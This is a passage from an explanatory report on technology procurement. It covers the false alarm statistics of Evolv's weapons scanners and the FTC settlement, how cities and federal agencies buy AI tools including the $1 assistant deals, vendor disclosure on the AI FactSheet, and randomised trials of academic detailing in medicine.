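12 ÷ (12 + 118) = 0.09

So about one alarm in eleven was correct, slightly worse than the one in eight for Epic's sepsis alerts at Michigan. The false alarm rate itself was fairly low, at 4.3% of scans. Most alarms were still false because hardly anyone was carrying a weapon. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

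Here *p* is the share of people carrying a weapon, *d* is the share of weapons the scanner detects, and *f* is the share of unarmed people who set it off.

Suppose that one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, and that the scanner detects 99% of guns and has the pilot's false alarm rate of 4.3%. Among a million riders, it would catch 99 of the 100 people with guns and also stop about 43,000 people without one, so about one alarm in 435 would be for a gun. Detecting all 100 would barely change that ratio. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

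The ratio of false alarms to weapons found can be even worse in schools. The district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, and the scanners detected five knives, according to NBC Chicago. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*, apparently describing the same data, reports more than 85,000 false alarms on laptops between August 2023 and April 2024, which works out to about 17,000 for every knife.

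A false alarm at a door takes less time to resolve than one in a hospital, since a guard may need only a few seconds to look in a bag. Metal detectors also produce many false alarms, but Evolv sold schools a scanner that was supposed to avoid them. Guards may stop paying attention to the scanner's alarms, as doctors did with Epic's.

The Legal Aid Society, which represents low-income New Yorkers, called the subway pilot "objectively a failure", but the pilot barely tested gun detection. If one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, even a perfect scanner would have a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. Armed riders may also have refused the search or turned back, and ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police did not disclose how many people refused. No one knows how many knives the scanners missed, either. The city could have learned far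 more by sending officers through with test weapons.

### What the FTC could order

The court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, its use of AI or the results of any testing. Evolv must have reliable evidence for any claim on these subjects when it makes the claim, but the order does not require it to publish that evidence or obtain it from outsiders. The company's own tests could therefore count if qualified people ran them objectively.

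Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024) notes in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that these were multi-year subscriptions with no right of cancellation. Schools qualified if they had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, and they had 60 days to decide. The order excluded any school or district that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Stadiums and hospitals got no cancellation right. The complaint cites a stabbing in the Utica school district, whose board bought its system in March 2022. The district may have missed the window by days, depending on when it signed.

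The exclusions presumably reflect the idea that buyers who had used the product were not relying on the advertising. That makes sense for false alarms, which a school notices on the first morning, but much less sense for missed weapons. A school learns that a scanner missed a knife only if somebody finds the knife later, so it could run a 30-day pilot, see no problems and still not know how many weapons got through.

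Evolv paid no fine and gave no refunds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the part of the law the FTC used here allows only injunctions, which are orders about future conduct. Ferguson thought that releasing schools from future payments was at the limit of that power. Holyoak thought it went too far because it rewrote contracts and in effect gave schools their money back. All five commissioners voted to bring the case, so the dispute was over the remedy, not whether Evolv had misled anyone.

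Enforcement was also slow. Evolv published its claim about a "fully independent" test in March 2022, disclosed in October 2023 that the FTC was investigating, and settled 13 months later. When the cancellation period ended in March 2025, a school that had signed a four-year lease in April 2022 would have had about a year of the lease left to cancel. Bad publicity changed the company's wording sooner. After the Utica stabbing, and well before the FTC acted, Evolv changed the promise on its home page from "Weapons-Free Zones" to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones".

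### Why most schools stayed

Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 customers eligible to cancel did so. Those five had 24 scanners, worth about $445,000 a year to Evolv. Four other customers bought more scanners. Evolv presented the result as proof that schools value the product.

*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* (Cera and Koppelman) quotes a customer who hoped to buy more scanners, though the outlet that published it has ties to investors. A Utah school district told KSL that weapons on campus had fallen since it installed the scanners. Deterrence could explain the drop, because a student who believes a scanner works may leave a knife at home even if it doesn't. But the district had no comparison group, and it can count only the weapons that somebody finds.

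Schools also had practical reasons to stay. A school that cancelled would have to buy metal detectors and hire people to run them, or explain to parents why it had stopped screening. Although the remedy let schools leave, the notice gave them little reason to reconsider and did little to correct what they believed about the scanner. The FTC dictated the notice's exact wording, which said that some of Evolv's marketing claims were misleading but not which ones. It did not mention knives, and schools had to follow a link to learn more.

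Evolv's interim chief executive said the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. But according to Ferguson, the complaint alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. A shareholder lawsuit filed in March 2024 over the company's claims was still ongoing in July 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

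Evolv has kept growing, and reported more than 1,200 customers by March 2026 (Evolv, 2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that it added 70 in the second quarter, some of them in education and healthcare. The company now also sells an AI bag scanner, which it says lets customers run Express at a higher sensitivity without long queues. Screening bags separately may well reduce the laptop alarms, but it makes the entrance more like the traditional checkpoint that Express was supposed to replace.

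The bag scanner received the same Homeland Security designation as Express in June 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Buyers of such products have few common standards. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) describes vendors' large claims about automatic weapons detection and calls for clearer testing standards.

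## Government buyers: sales demonstrations, near-free offers and vendor disclosure forms

City governments use some AI that residents never see, and sometimes a city's own IT department learns about it only after someone has bought it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities about how their cities buy AI.

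### What city staff learn from a demonstration

The interviews ran from December 2023 to June 2024. Most participants worked in IT or innovation departments, and ten of the 19 worked for cities with more than 500,000 people. The researchers started with their own professional contacts and asked them to introduce others. Staff in a typical small city probably know less about AI than this group did, so the problems may well be worse there. The researchers did not interview vendors, so the accounts of vendors' behavior come only from the government side.

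Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves, and staff often learned about the technology from vendors. Sales representatives strongly influenced what staff believed AI could do and what might go wrong with it, mainly through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches.

Vendors often left out basic facts unless somebody asked, and staff in cities without AI standards often did not know what to ask. When one city bought a chatbot, its team did not consider that it might invent answers, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. One purchasing specialist said she did not really know what the risks of AI were, and that she was not doing her job if she could not protect the city from them.

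Asking vendors for information did not always help, because they often replied that it was proprietary. Three participants had asked for accuracy figures broken down by group, such as race or sex, and did not get them. When vendors did answer, staff could not always evaluate what they were told. A privacy manager said her department could ask for a model's R-squared value, which measures how closely its predictions match the data, but had no way to tell whether the number was good. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, so staff could not compare one vendor's figures with another's.

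In a formal competition, the demonstration comes fairly late. In one city, about ten employees score each written proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then meet to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A polished demonstration therefore helps only a vendor that has already scored well. But vendors write the proposals too, and the cities couldn't use a paywalled system until they had signed a contract. After harms appeared, three participants regretted how they had negotiated a contract. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, discovered that its contract allowed five phone calls for support.

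Vendors often provided no performance figures after the sale either. Staff in one city that had bought a gunshot detection system had to devise their own way to measure whether it worked. Seven participants thought monitoring performance was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report that its product is failing.

Some vendors were open about their products' limits. One company told a city where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places. But participants told many more stories about vendors who would not cooperate.

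### Purchases that skip the review

Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal competition. They did not count purchases, so the true share is uncertain, but the purchasing routes they describe are easy to use.

AI tools avoid procurement review mainly by having a low price. Cities let employees buy cheap things with a government payment card without consulting the purchasing department. One procurement director explained that the price limit is meant to sort purchases by risk, so that reviewers can focus on expensive ones. This works for pencils, but a free AI tool can do a lot of harm. A generative AI pilot in one city cost $5, and an employee in another used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its maker, which might then have used it to improve its models.

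Cities can also "piggyback" on another government's existing contract, often without renegotiating it. Some vendors give their products away, as Palantir did when it donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Others add AI to software that cities already use, much as Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals through their records system. Six participants described struggling to switch off these features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

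Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free tools. Such a review works only if the reviewer can stop a purchase. In a city whose policy required a review, an IT director turned down a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could not stop purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

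### AI assistants for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, announced that any federal agency could give all its staff ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. The deal also included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models (GSA, 2025). The previous price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Anthropic offered its assistant, Claude, for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. All three deals were part of OneGov, a programme through which GSA negotiates software prices for the whole government.

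The deals soon drew objections from Ask Sage, an AI company run by Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force. The company filed two formal protests, arguing that the deals avoided the rules on competition and pricing and would lock agencies in, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Chaillan had a commercial interest in the outcome, since few companies can compete with a price of $1. But Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing at George Washington University, made a similar argument about lock-in. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that she pointed out that federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost opening prices, because the buyer may have little bargaining power left once it depends on the product.

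The deals resemble the free samples that drug representatives leave with doctors. The maker gives away a little in the hope of selling much more later.

The parallel is imperfect because a doctor never pays for the drug, whereas an agency pays for its own renewal, though with taxpayers' money. A large agency can also bargain in a way that a patient can't. But switching may be harder for an agency than for a patient, because staff save projects, learn which instructions work and build the assistant into their routines. Tillipman said at a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to delete her own Claude account.

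A simple condition shows why these habits matter. Suppose two assistants are equally good. An agency that already uses one of them will keep it as long as

*p* ≤ *r* + *s*

where *p* is the renewal price, *r* is the rival's price and *s* is the cost of switching, all per user per year. Before anyone has used either product, *s* is about zero and the vendors have to compete on price. If a year of habits raises *s* to $100, the current vendor can charge $100 more than its rival and still keep the customer. The agency may come out ahead anyway, because it got the first year almost free. At the old price of $191, that free year would pay for the $100 overcharge for almost two years, after which the agency would be losing money on the deal. The $100 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

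The best argument for the offers is that they let agencies try products cheaply. In a GSA press release, senior official Laura Stanton said agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". That is an advantage, since the Los Angeles schools bought a chatbot that did not exist yet, and the cities in the interview study often had to sign before they could use a product. With several assistants available for almost nothing, a federal agency could have compared them on its own work and kept the best one.

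A trial produces evidence only if somebody measures the results. An agency could have given an assistant to half of its offices, chosen at random, and compared how quickly and accurately each half handled cases. GSA has instead publicised orders, access and savings. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency considers which offers "may not have taken flight so much" when deciding what to offer next. Popularity is some evidence of usefulness, since employees would probably drop a chatbot that wasted their time, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because they may not notice that a fluent summary is wrong.

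The savings figure is even less informative. GSA says the AI deals saved $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees. That is $400 per employee, about twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT. If GSA counted the difference between the normal and promotional prices as savings, it assumed that agencies would otherwise have bought assistants for everyone at the normal price, which seems unlikely.

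### What happened when the offers ended

The original deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. A few weeks earlier, agencies still did not know what they would pay next. According to Google's page at a government software distributor, customers would have to renew at a per-user price. Anthropic's page listed no renewal terms. The federal chief information officer had said in December 2025 that he did not expect the price to stay at $1 and that he expected vendors to justify the new price with data on usage and costs.

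| Assistant | Introductory price | End of the offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage-based prices for 27 months |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 (reports differ on whether per agency or per user) | 31 October 2026, after an extension | 40% off usage-based prices |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not yet announced |

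The Gemini dates come from *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Will reports that GSA posted the second extension on its website two days after the previous one had expired.

Under usage-based pricing, an agency pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Neither new deal requires a minimum purchase, so an agency that gets little out of the assistant can cut its bill by using it less. But the bill is hard to predict. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. An agency that spent a year encouraging all its employees to use a $1 assistant will now pay more as more of them use it.

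The clearest sign of dependence came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to its staff in December 2025, after the $1 offer. In October 2026, with the offer about to end, the department announced that it intended to pay Anthropic without an open competition so that the service could continue. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) lists the needs that the department said only Claude could meet. They include chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, which any leading assistant can do. Tillipman read the notice as an admission that the department depended on Claude, and said that avoiding the trouble of switching was "not a normal justification" for skipping competition. The department described the award as a stopgap and plans to hold a competition later.

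However, one part of the same department, the FDA, had already begun to switch. Earlier in 2026, it started moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic across the government during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Agencies can evidently change supplier when they have to, but the department's notice suggests that at least some would rather not do so over a higher price.

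The renewals look less alarming than critics feared. Both new prices are well below the vendors' standard prices, and agencies can still choose among several suppliers. But it is hard to judge from a percentage discount whether a price is fair, since the vendor also sets the standard price, and the first bills under the new terms will take time to arrive. The offers also didn't show agencies which assistant works best.

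### What vendors write on the AI FactSheet

A standard list of questions can help buyers who do not know what to ask. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote one called the AI FactSheet. The coalition now has more than 600 public bodies as members. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance, whether anyone has evaluated it independently, and when it works badly. Vendors who want to join the coalition or sell to its members generally have to fill it in, but they decide how much to write. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete rather than accurate, and lists completed forms in a searchable public registry.

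*Disclosure or Marketing?* analysed 39 completed forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale, from little or no relevant information to a substantive answer, and settled disagreements by discussion. The study also included interviews with nine people at vendors and ten public officials.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that subject. They were much worse on training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images". Another ten named the type of data but usually left out where it came from or whom it described. The remaining seven gave a substantive answer.

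Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor named a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, without giving a number. Some other vendors gave numbers that meant little, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. None reported a result on a publicly available dataset. Several gave business figures instead, including a reduction of "70 to 90 percent" in the time it takes to write a report. Buyers would want to know that too, but it doesn't show whether the reports are worse.

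The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. These vendors had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes responsible AI, and companies that avoid the coalition may well disclose less. The researchers are also experts, so a purchasing officer would presumably learn even less from the same answers.

Some officials wanted to use the forms to judge whether a product was good and safe enough for their city, but the answers rarely allowed it. They often relied instead on certificates for security and management practices, which don't show whether a model is accurate or biased. Other officials had little interest in technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know only how the product would solve the problem. That suited vendors, many of whom treated the form as advertising. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on his product, and the answers included promises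 to "revolutionize government operations".

The forms seem to have worked best as a way to start a conversation, and the paper recommends using them that way. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the city was not trying to catch it out. If a vendor says only that people review the system's output for bias, an official can also ask who those people are and what they check.

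This is sensible advice for an official who knows what to ask next, but a vendor that knows an official well may only find it easier to sell, not disclose more. The interviews cannot show which happens more often. Drug representatives also build trust over many meetings, and doctors who like them do not necessarily get better information.

### Why silence should unravel

An argument from economics implies that a voluntary form should work much better than this. If buyers assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

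Suppose five vendors sell software that checks building permit applications. Their products judge 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of applications correctly. Each vendor knows its own figure. Buyers know the five figures but not which vendor has which, and they will pay more for software they expect to be more accurate. A vendor can publish its true figure for free or say nothing, but cannot publish a false one.

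If no vendor publishes, buyers expect 70% from each, the average of the five. The two best vendors can do better by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that the vendors that haven't published are the three worst, and expect only 60% from them. The 70% vendor now gains by publishing too, and the same reasoning continues down the ranking.

| Vendors still silent | What buyers expect of them | Who gains by publishing |
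|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% | 70% | The 90% and 80% vendors |
| 70%, 60%, 50% | 60% | The 70% vendor |
| 60%, 50% | 55% | The 60% vendor |
| 50% | 50% | Nobody |

If the argument holds, only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Buyers then know every product's accuracy even though no law requires disclosure. But on the real forms, more than half of the vendors gave no performance results. It is hard to believe that so many were the worst in their market, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for these buyers and sellers.

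### Where the argument fails

Publishing may have a cost. Vendors told the researchers that anything they write to a government can become public under freedom of information laws and reach their competitors. A vendor with accuracy *a* publishes only if

*a* − *c* > *m*

where *c* is the cost of publishing, measured in points of accuracy, and *m* is what buyers expect of the vendors that stay silent. If *c* is 12, the 90% vendor still publishes. That lowers *m* to 65, so the 80% vendor publishes too, because 80 − 12 = 68. The remaining three then have an average of 60, and the 70% vendor would be left with only 58 if it published. It therefore stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it from the two worse ones. This may explain much of the silence about training data and methods, which one vendor called "our edge". It explains less of the silence about results, because a competitor can't copy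 a product from its accuracy score.

Buyers may also be unsure whether a test exists. Suppose that each vendor has an even chance of having tested its product, and that a vendor with no test has nothing to publish. The vendors that tested and got 90%, 80% or 70% publish. Those that got 60% or 50% keep quiet, and buyers can't distinguish them from vendors that never ran a test. On average, the untested half of the market has an accuracy of 70%, and the fifth of the market that is hiding a bad result has an accuracy of 55%. What buyers should expect from a silent vendor is therefore

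(0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 55) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 66

So a vendor whose test came out at 50% can be taken for one that scored 66% if it leaves the result out. The 18 forms that named a measure but gave no number fit this description well, since a reader cannot tell whether the vendor withheld a poor result or never had one. When vendors don't describe their training data, it is often because they don't know what it was. Many build their products on another company's large model and cannot find out what went into it.

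The argument also assumes that buyers can trust a published figure. If vendors can safely exaggerate, all five will claim 90%. Buyers will then ignore the claims and expect 70% from everyone, and the best vendor will gain nothing from being honest. The law forbids deceptive claims, but the case against Evolv took years. A vendor that writes "internal testing" on a form gives the buyer no way to check the number, and the coalition does not check it either. A figure would be much more credible if it came from a test that met the conditions Evolv's stadium test failed, such as having an independent tester control the design and the report.

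Finally, some buyers draw no conclusion from a vendor's silence. If they still expect 70% from any vendor that says nothing, only the two best vendors publish, and the two worst get more credit than they deserve. The city that bought a chatbot without discussing accuracy is an example, because staff who have not thought of a risk will not notice that the vendor left it out. The IT director who turned down a product over "proprietary" performance figures acted as the theory predicts buyers will. But if IT directors elsewhere cannot block a purchase, vendors lose little by withholding the figures from them.

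All of these assumptions seem to fail at least sometimes, but the lack of trustworthy figures is probably the most basic problem. If inattentive buyers were the only obstacle, vendors with good products would still gain by publishing convincing results, and very few of these vendors did. They may have had no good way to produce such results. Johnson and colleagues found that there were no standard datasets for testing the kinds of AI that cities buy, so even an excellent vendor could report only its own test on its own data. If cities penalized vendors for not publishing results, they would mostly get more numbers that they could not check.

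Making the form compulsory would not solve this by itself, because vendors could still answer vaguely. The rule would have to specify the figure and the test, much as the law on payments to doctors specifies what companies must report, and even that law seems to have changed prescribing very little. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they would like a third party to vet products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* advises the coalition not to base any quality certificate on the forms alone and suggests that governments tell each other how their purchases turned out. A city that had used the permit software for a year could count the mistakes and share the number with the next buyer, who would learn far more from it than Miami-Dade's school board learned from the list of AllHere's customers.

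## Academic detailing: independent visits modelled on sales visits

City staff who buy AI would like a third party to vet products, but an independent assessment helps only if the people choosing the product hear about it and act on it. Medicine had the same problem decades earlier. Busy doctors did not read the journals that published good evidence, while drug representatives came to their offices with their own version of it. In the early 1980s two Harvard researchers, Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai, tried sending pharmacists to visit doctors in the same way, but with nothing to sell. Health services in several countries have since run such programmes, called academic detailing.

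### What Avorn and Soumerai borrowed

According to Harvard Magazine's *"Unsales" Pitches*, Avorn noticed as a trainee doctor in the 1970s that doctors' prescriptions did not seem to match the science he was learning. Soumerai and Avorn (1990) interviewed and videotaped former drug representatives, as they describe in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*. They concluded that ordinary medical education often fails because it assumes that information alone changes decisions. For example, a doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller because patients ask for it will not stop after reading how well aspirin works.

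Before writing any material, the programme's designers found out why doctors prescribed as they did. Many doctors knew that certain drugs for poor circulation in the legs did little, but patients expected a prescription. The programme gave these doctors a leaflet with a space for prescribing exercise instead.

Soumerai and Avorn also chose whom to visit as sellers do, using public insurance records to find doctors who prescribed a lot of the drugs in question. They kept to a few points, repeated them and came back later to ask how the change had gone. They raised awkward counterarguments themselves, as good sales representatives do. When doctors at one teaching hospital believed a marketing claim that one antibiotic was gentler on the kidneys than another, the team brought up the claim and supplied studies that had found no meaningful difference.

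They left out the commissions and free samples. They considered one gift, an empty sample pack labelled "The Best Antibiotic Therapy for Viral Upper Respiratory Infections", but never used it.

Avorn and Soumerai (1983), in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, tested the method on 435 physicians in four states. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive visits and printed material, printed material alone, or nothing. The researchers wanted the visits to reduce the use of cephalexin (an antibiotic), propoxyphene (a painkiller) and drugs meant to widen blood vessels, all of which they thought doctors were overusing.

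Doctors in the visited group reduced their prescribing of these drugs by 14% compared with doctors who received nothing. *Can academic detailing reduce opioid prescriptions in chronic non-cancer pain?* (Espnes, Nøst and colleagues, 2023) reports that they also did significantly better than doctors who received only printed material. The conversation therefore seems to have mattered more than the printed information.

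Of the doctors assigned to visits, 92% agreed to meet the pharmacist. Those who made time for a second visit changed their prescribing about twice as much, but they may have been more willing to change anyway. The 14% is a relative fall, so a doctor who used to write 100 of these prescriptions would now write 86. Most later studies report percentage points instead, so their figures can't be compared directly with this one.

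The pharmacists needed about two days of formal training. They watched videos of a former representative presenting the drugs to Avorn, who played a hostile, an indifferent and a receptive doctor in turn. They then practised on each other and on real doctors outside the study. Commercial representatives in one European survey had trained for 14 weeks on average, but the pharmacists already knew the pharmacology.

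### A visit, step by step

*Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination* (Pinto, Heleno and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical visit, which lasts 15 to 20 minutes. The visitor introduces herself and checks that the doctor still has time. She asks open questions about how the doctor usually treats the condition and uses the answers to decide which points to stress. She then presents the main messages using a brochure, invites objections and answers them. At the end she sums up, encourages the doctor to commit to a change, and leaves a short guide to use with patients.

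Much of this would be familiar to a drug representative. The questions serve a similar purpose in both kinds of visit, since a doctor's answers reveal what would change his mind. Chirag Rathod, a pharmacist who makes independent visits in Illinois, warns colleagues against trying to cover the whole brochure in one visit.

The visitors are usually pharmacists, doctors or nurses. In Norway, the pharmacists and clinical pharmacologists who make the visits work for public hospitals. Espnes and colleagues report that these visitors take a three-day course in the method and another day of training for the campaign.

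Alosa Health, an American non-profit that runs such programmes, has medical advisers review the trials and guidelines on a topic. Ellen Dancel, who directs the development of its materials, described the next steps to the National Resource Center for Academic Detailing, which trains visitors. Her team asks specialists what they wish family doctors knew before referring a patient, and it shows drafts to groups of prescribers. Visitors also try out the material, and sometimes find that graphics the team loved don't work in a real conversation. An update takes two to three months, and a new topic takes four to six.

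To keep commercial money out, Alosa Health forbids its staff and core advisers to accept consulting fees from drug companies, according to its *FAQs*. But Avorn disclosed in *Educational outreach ("academic detailing") to improve the quality and affordability of prescribing* that his research division took occasional unrestricted grants from drug companies, while state and federal governments paid for most of the visits.

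Governments and insurers have an interest in what visitors say, because they pay for the drugs. Dancel said one of her first questions is whether the funder has a message it wants to convey. A funder's wish to save money does patients no harm when two drugs work equally well. But a visitor could push a cheap drug too hard, though doctors can at least check the references.

### How much visits change prescribing

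In 2007 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical research, summarised 69 randomised trials of such visits with more than 15,000 health professionals. Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, give the review's median improvement in prescribing as 5.6 percentage points in one place and 4.8 in another. Pinto and colleagues also give 4.8 for prescribing, so the higher figure probably covers other kinds of medical practice as well. With a typical effect of about five points, if half of patients were getting the recommended drug before the visits, about 55% would get it afterwards.

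Rome and colleagues reviewed the studies published since then, up to the end of 2022. They found 118, but nearly half had no comparison group, so they drew their conclusions from the 36 with the lowest risk of bias. In 25 of these, at least one measure of prescribing improved. The median change was 4.0 points.

It is fairer to count each measure separately than to count the studies that improved "at least one", because a study with more measures has more chances to improve one. The 36 studies had 67 measures in total, and 36 of those measures improved significantly. If visits had no effect, chance alone would produce about two significant improvements. So visits work on the whole, though unpublished failures could make them look more effective than they are.

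Most of the 36 studies combined visits with something else, such as figures on the doctor's own prescribing or reminders in the records software, so the 4.0 points are not the effect of conversation alone. Combined visits improved 26 of 38 measures, compared with 10 of 29 for visits alone. The median changes were 5.4 and 1.6 points, although that difference could be due to chance. Meetings with one doctor at a time also did better than other formats, improving 20 of 29 measures compared with 16 of 38. Nobody assigned studies to these formats at random, so other differences between the studies may explain part of both gaps.

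The results also vary widely. In Nepal, four short visits to each health worker raised compliance with guidelines on childhood diarrhoea by 48.5 points. In a trial with 828 practitioners in Pennsylvania, a single visit made no difference to osteoporosis care. Visits can improve practice most where it is far from the guideline.

The review's authors are not neutral about the method. Dancel works for Alosa, and Avorn, another of the eight, is Alosa's chief clinical consultant and a co-founder of the national training centre, according to *Interventional Pharmacoepidemiology* (Avorn, 2024). The review also began as a project for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs a large programme of visits to its own doctors. However, three other authors rated the studies for bias, and the review reports that 11 of the 36 studies found no improvement.

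Software can sometimes do the same job as a visit. One trial in the review tested computer alerts meant to reduce the use of heavily marketed sleeping pills in 14 American practices. The alerts worked about as well alone as with a group teaching session. Buising, Thursky and colleagues (2008), in *Improving antibiotic prescribing for adults with community acquired pneumonia*, found that decision software in an emergency department improved antibiotic choices more than visits had. Junior staff there changed about every three months, so many of the doctors who had been visited soon left.

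### The Belgian and Portuguese trials

The largest test of a national service was in Belgium, where an independent centre called Farmaka sent visitors to family doctors at the government's expense. *The implementation of academic detailing and its effectiveness on appropriate prescribing* (Bruyndonckx, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 3,529 practices that Farmaka had visited before. In 2013, Farmaka offered half of them a 15-to-20-minute visit about pain relief for osteoarthritis. The doctors did not know they were in a trial. The researchers used insurance records to track prescriptions for patients aged 60 and over from six months before the visit to six months after.

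| Advice | What the researchers measured | Effect of the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Try treatment without drugs first | Share of patients on a painkiller | No clear change |
| Keep paracetamol doses moderate | Average dose per patient | No clear change |
| If an anti-inflammatory is needed, choose ibuprofen or naproxen | Share of patients on anti-inflammatories who got one of these two | Odds 19% higher |
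| Add a drug to protect the stomach in patients at risk | Share of patients on anti-inflammatories who also got one | No clear change |

Before the visits, ibuprofen and naproxen made up about 29% of anti-inflammatory prescriptions. A 19% increase in the odds would raise that share to roughly 33%, a gain of nearly four points, about what the reviews would predict. But a gain like this occurred for only one piece of advice in four.

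Bruyndonckx and colleagues suggest that doctors find it easier to swap one drug for a similar, safer one than to stop prescribing. Soumerai and Avorn had similarly urged visitors always to offer an alternative. Visitors in Norway had this difficulty during a campaign against long-term opioid use, because their brochure listed options to try but gave no clear solution. In a non-randomised study, the number of opioid users fell in visited districts relative to unvisited ones in one Norwegian region, but not in another.

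The Belgian advice on paracetamol was also questionable. Later research found that the drug does little for osteoarthritis, and the visitors thought the topic was out of date. Doctors who ignored that advice may have been right. Patients can also buy paracetamol without a prescription, and the insurance records would miss those purchases.

About a quarter of the practices assigned to a visit never received one. This diluted the measured effect, but the other three measures did not consistently improve when those practices were left out. Rome and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias, so they did not include it in their 36 studies. It is still useful because it tested a real service on ordinary doctors who had not volunteered for research.

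The Portuguese trial found no effect from the visits. Pinto and colleagues recruited 239 family doctors in 38 practices around Lisbon and randomly assigned the practices. Doctors in one group were to receive three visits, each about a different national guideline. The visitors completed 322 of the 360 planned visits and nearly always delivered the full content.

Eighteen months later, omeprazole, the cheap stomach drug that the guideline preferred, made up 46% of prescriptions in its class among visited doctors and 47% among the others. The visits also did not reduce use of a blood thinner or of COX-2 inhibitors, anti-inflammatories that the guideline reserved for certain patients at risk of stomach trouble. Spending on the drugs did not differ between the two groups.

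The omeprazole result is more likely due to doctors having little left to change than to the difficulty of stopping a drug. The advice was to swap one drug for another that worked as well and cost less, and similar advice had succeeded in Belgium. Of 233 practices approached, 193 did not reply, declined or had too few willing doctors, and the doctors who volunteered already followed the prescribing guidelines more closely than the researchers had expected. Portuguese doctors could also see the guidelines in their prescribing software, and some earned bonuses partly for following such advice. Specialists may also have started many of the prescriptions, which a family doctor would hesitate to change.

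The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had designed it to detect a difference of five percentage points, more than the median effect in the 2025 review. Six months after the visits, COX-2 inhibitors made up 11.6% of anti-inflammatories among visited doctors and 15.7% among the others. After adjusting for the difference at the start, the gap was 2.7 points, which could be chance, and it had disappeared by 18 months. Doctors received only one visit per guideline, without the follow-up that seemed to help in 1983.

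Pinto and three colleagues had helped write the guidelines, and members of the research team made some of the visits. They had good reason to hope the visits would work, which makes their negative result more convincing. They advised against adopting such visits widely without testing them locally first.

### What visits cost, and who pays

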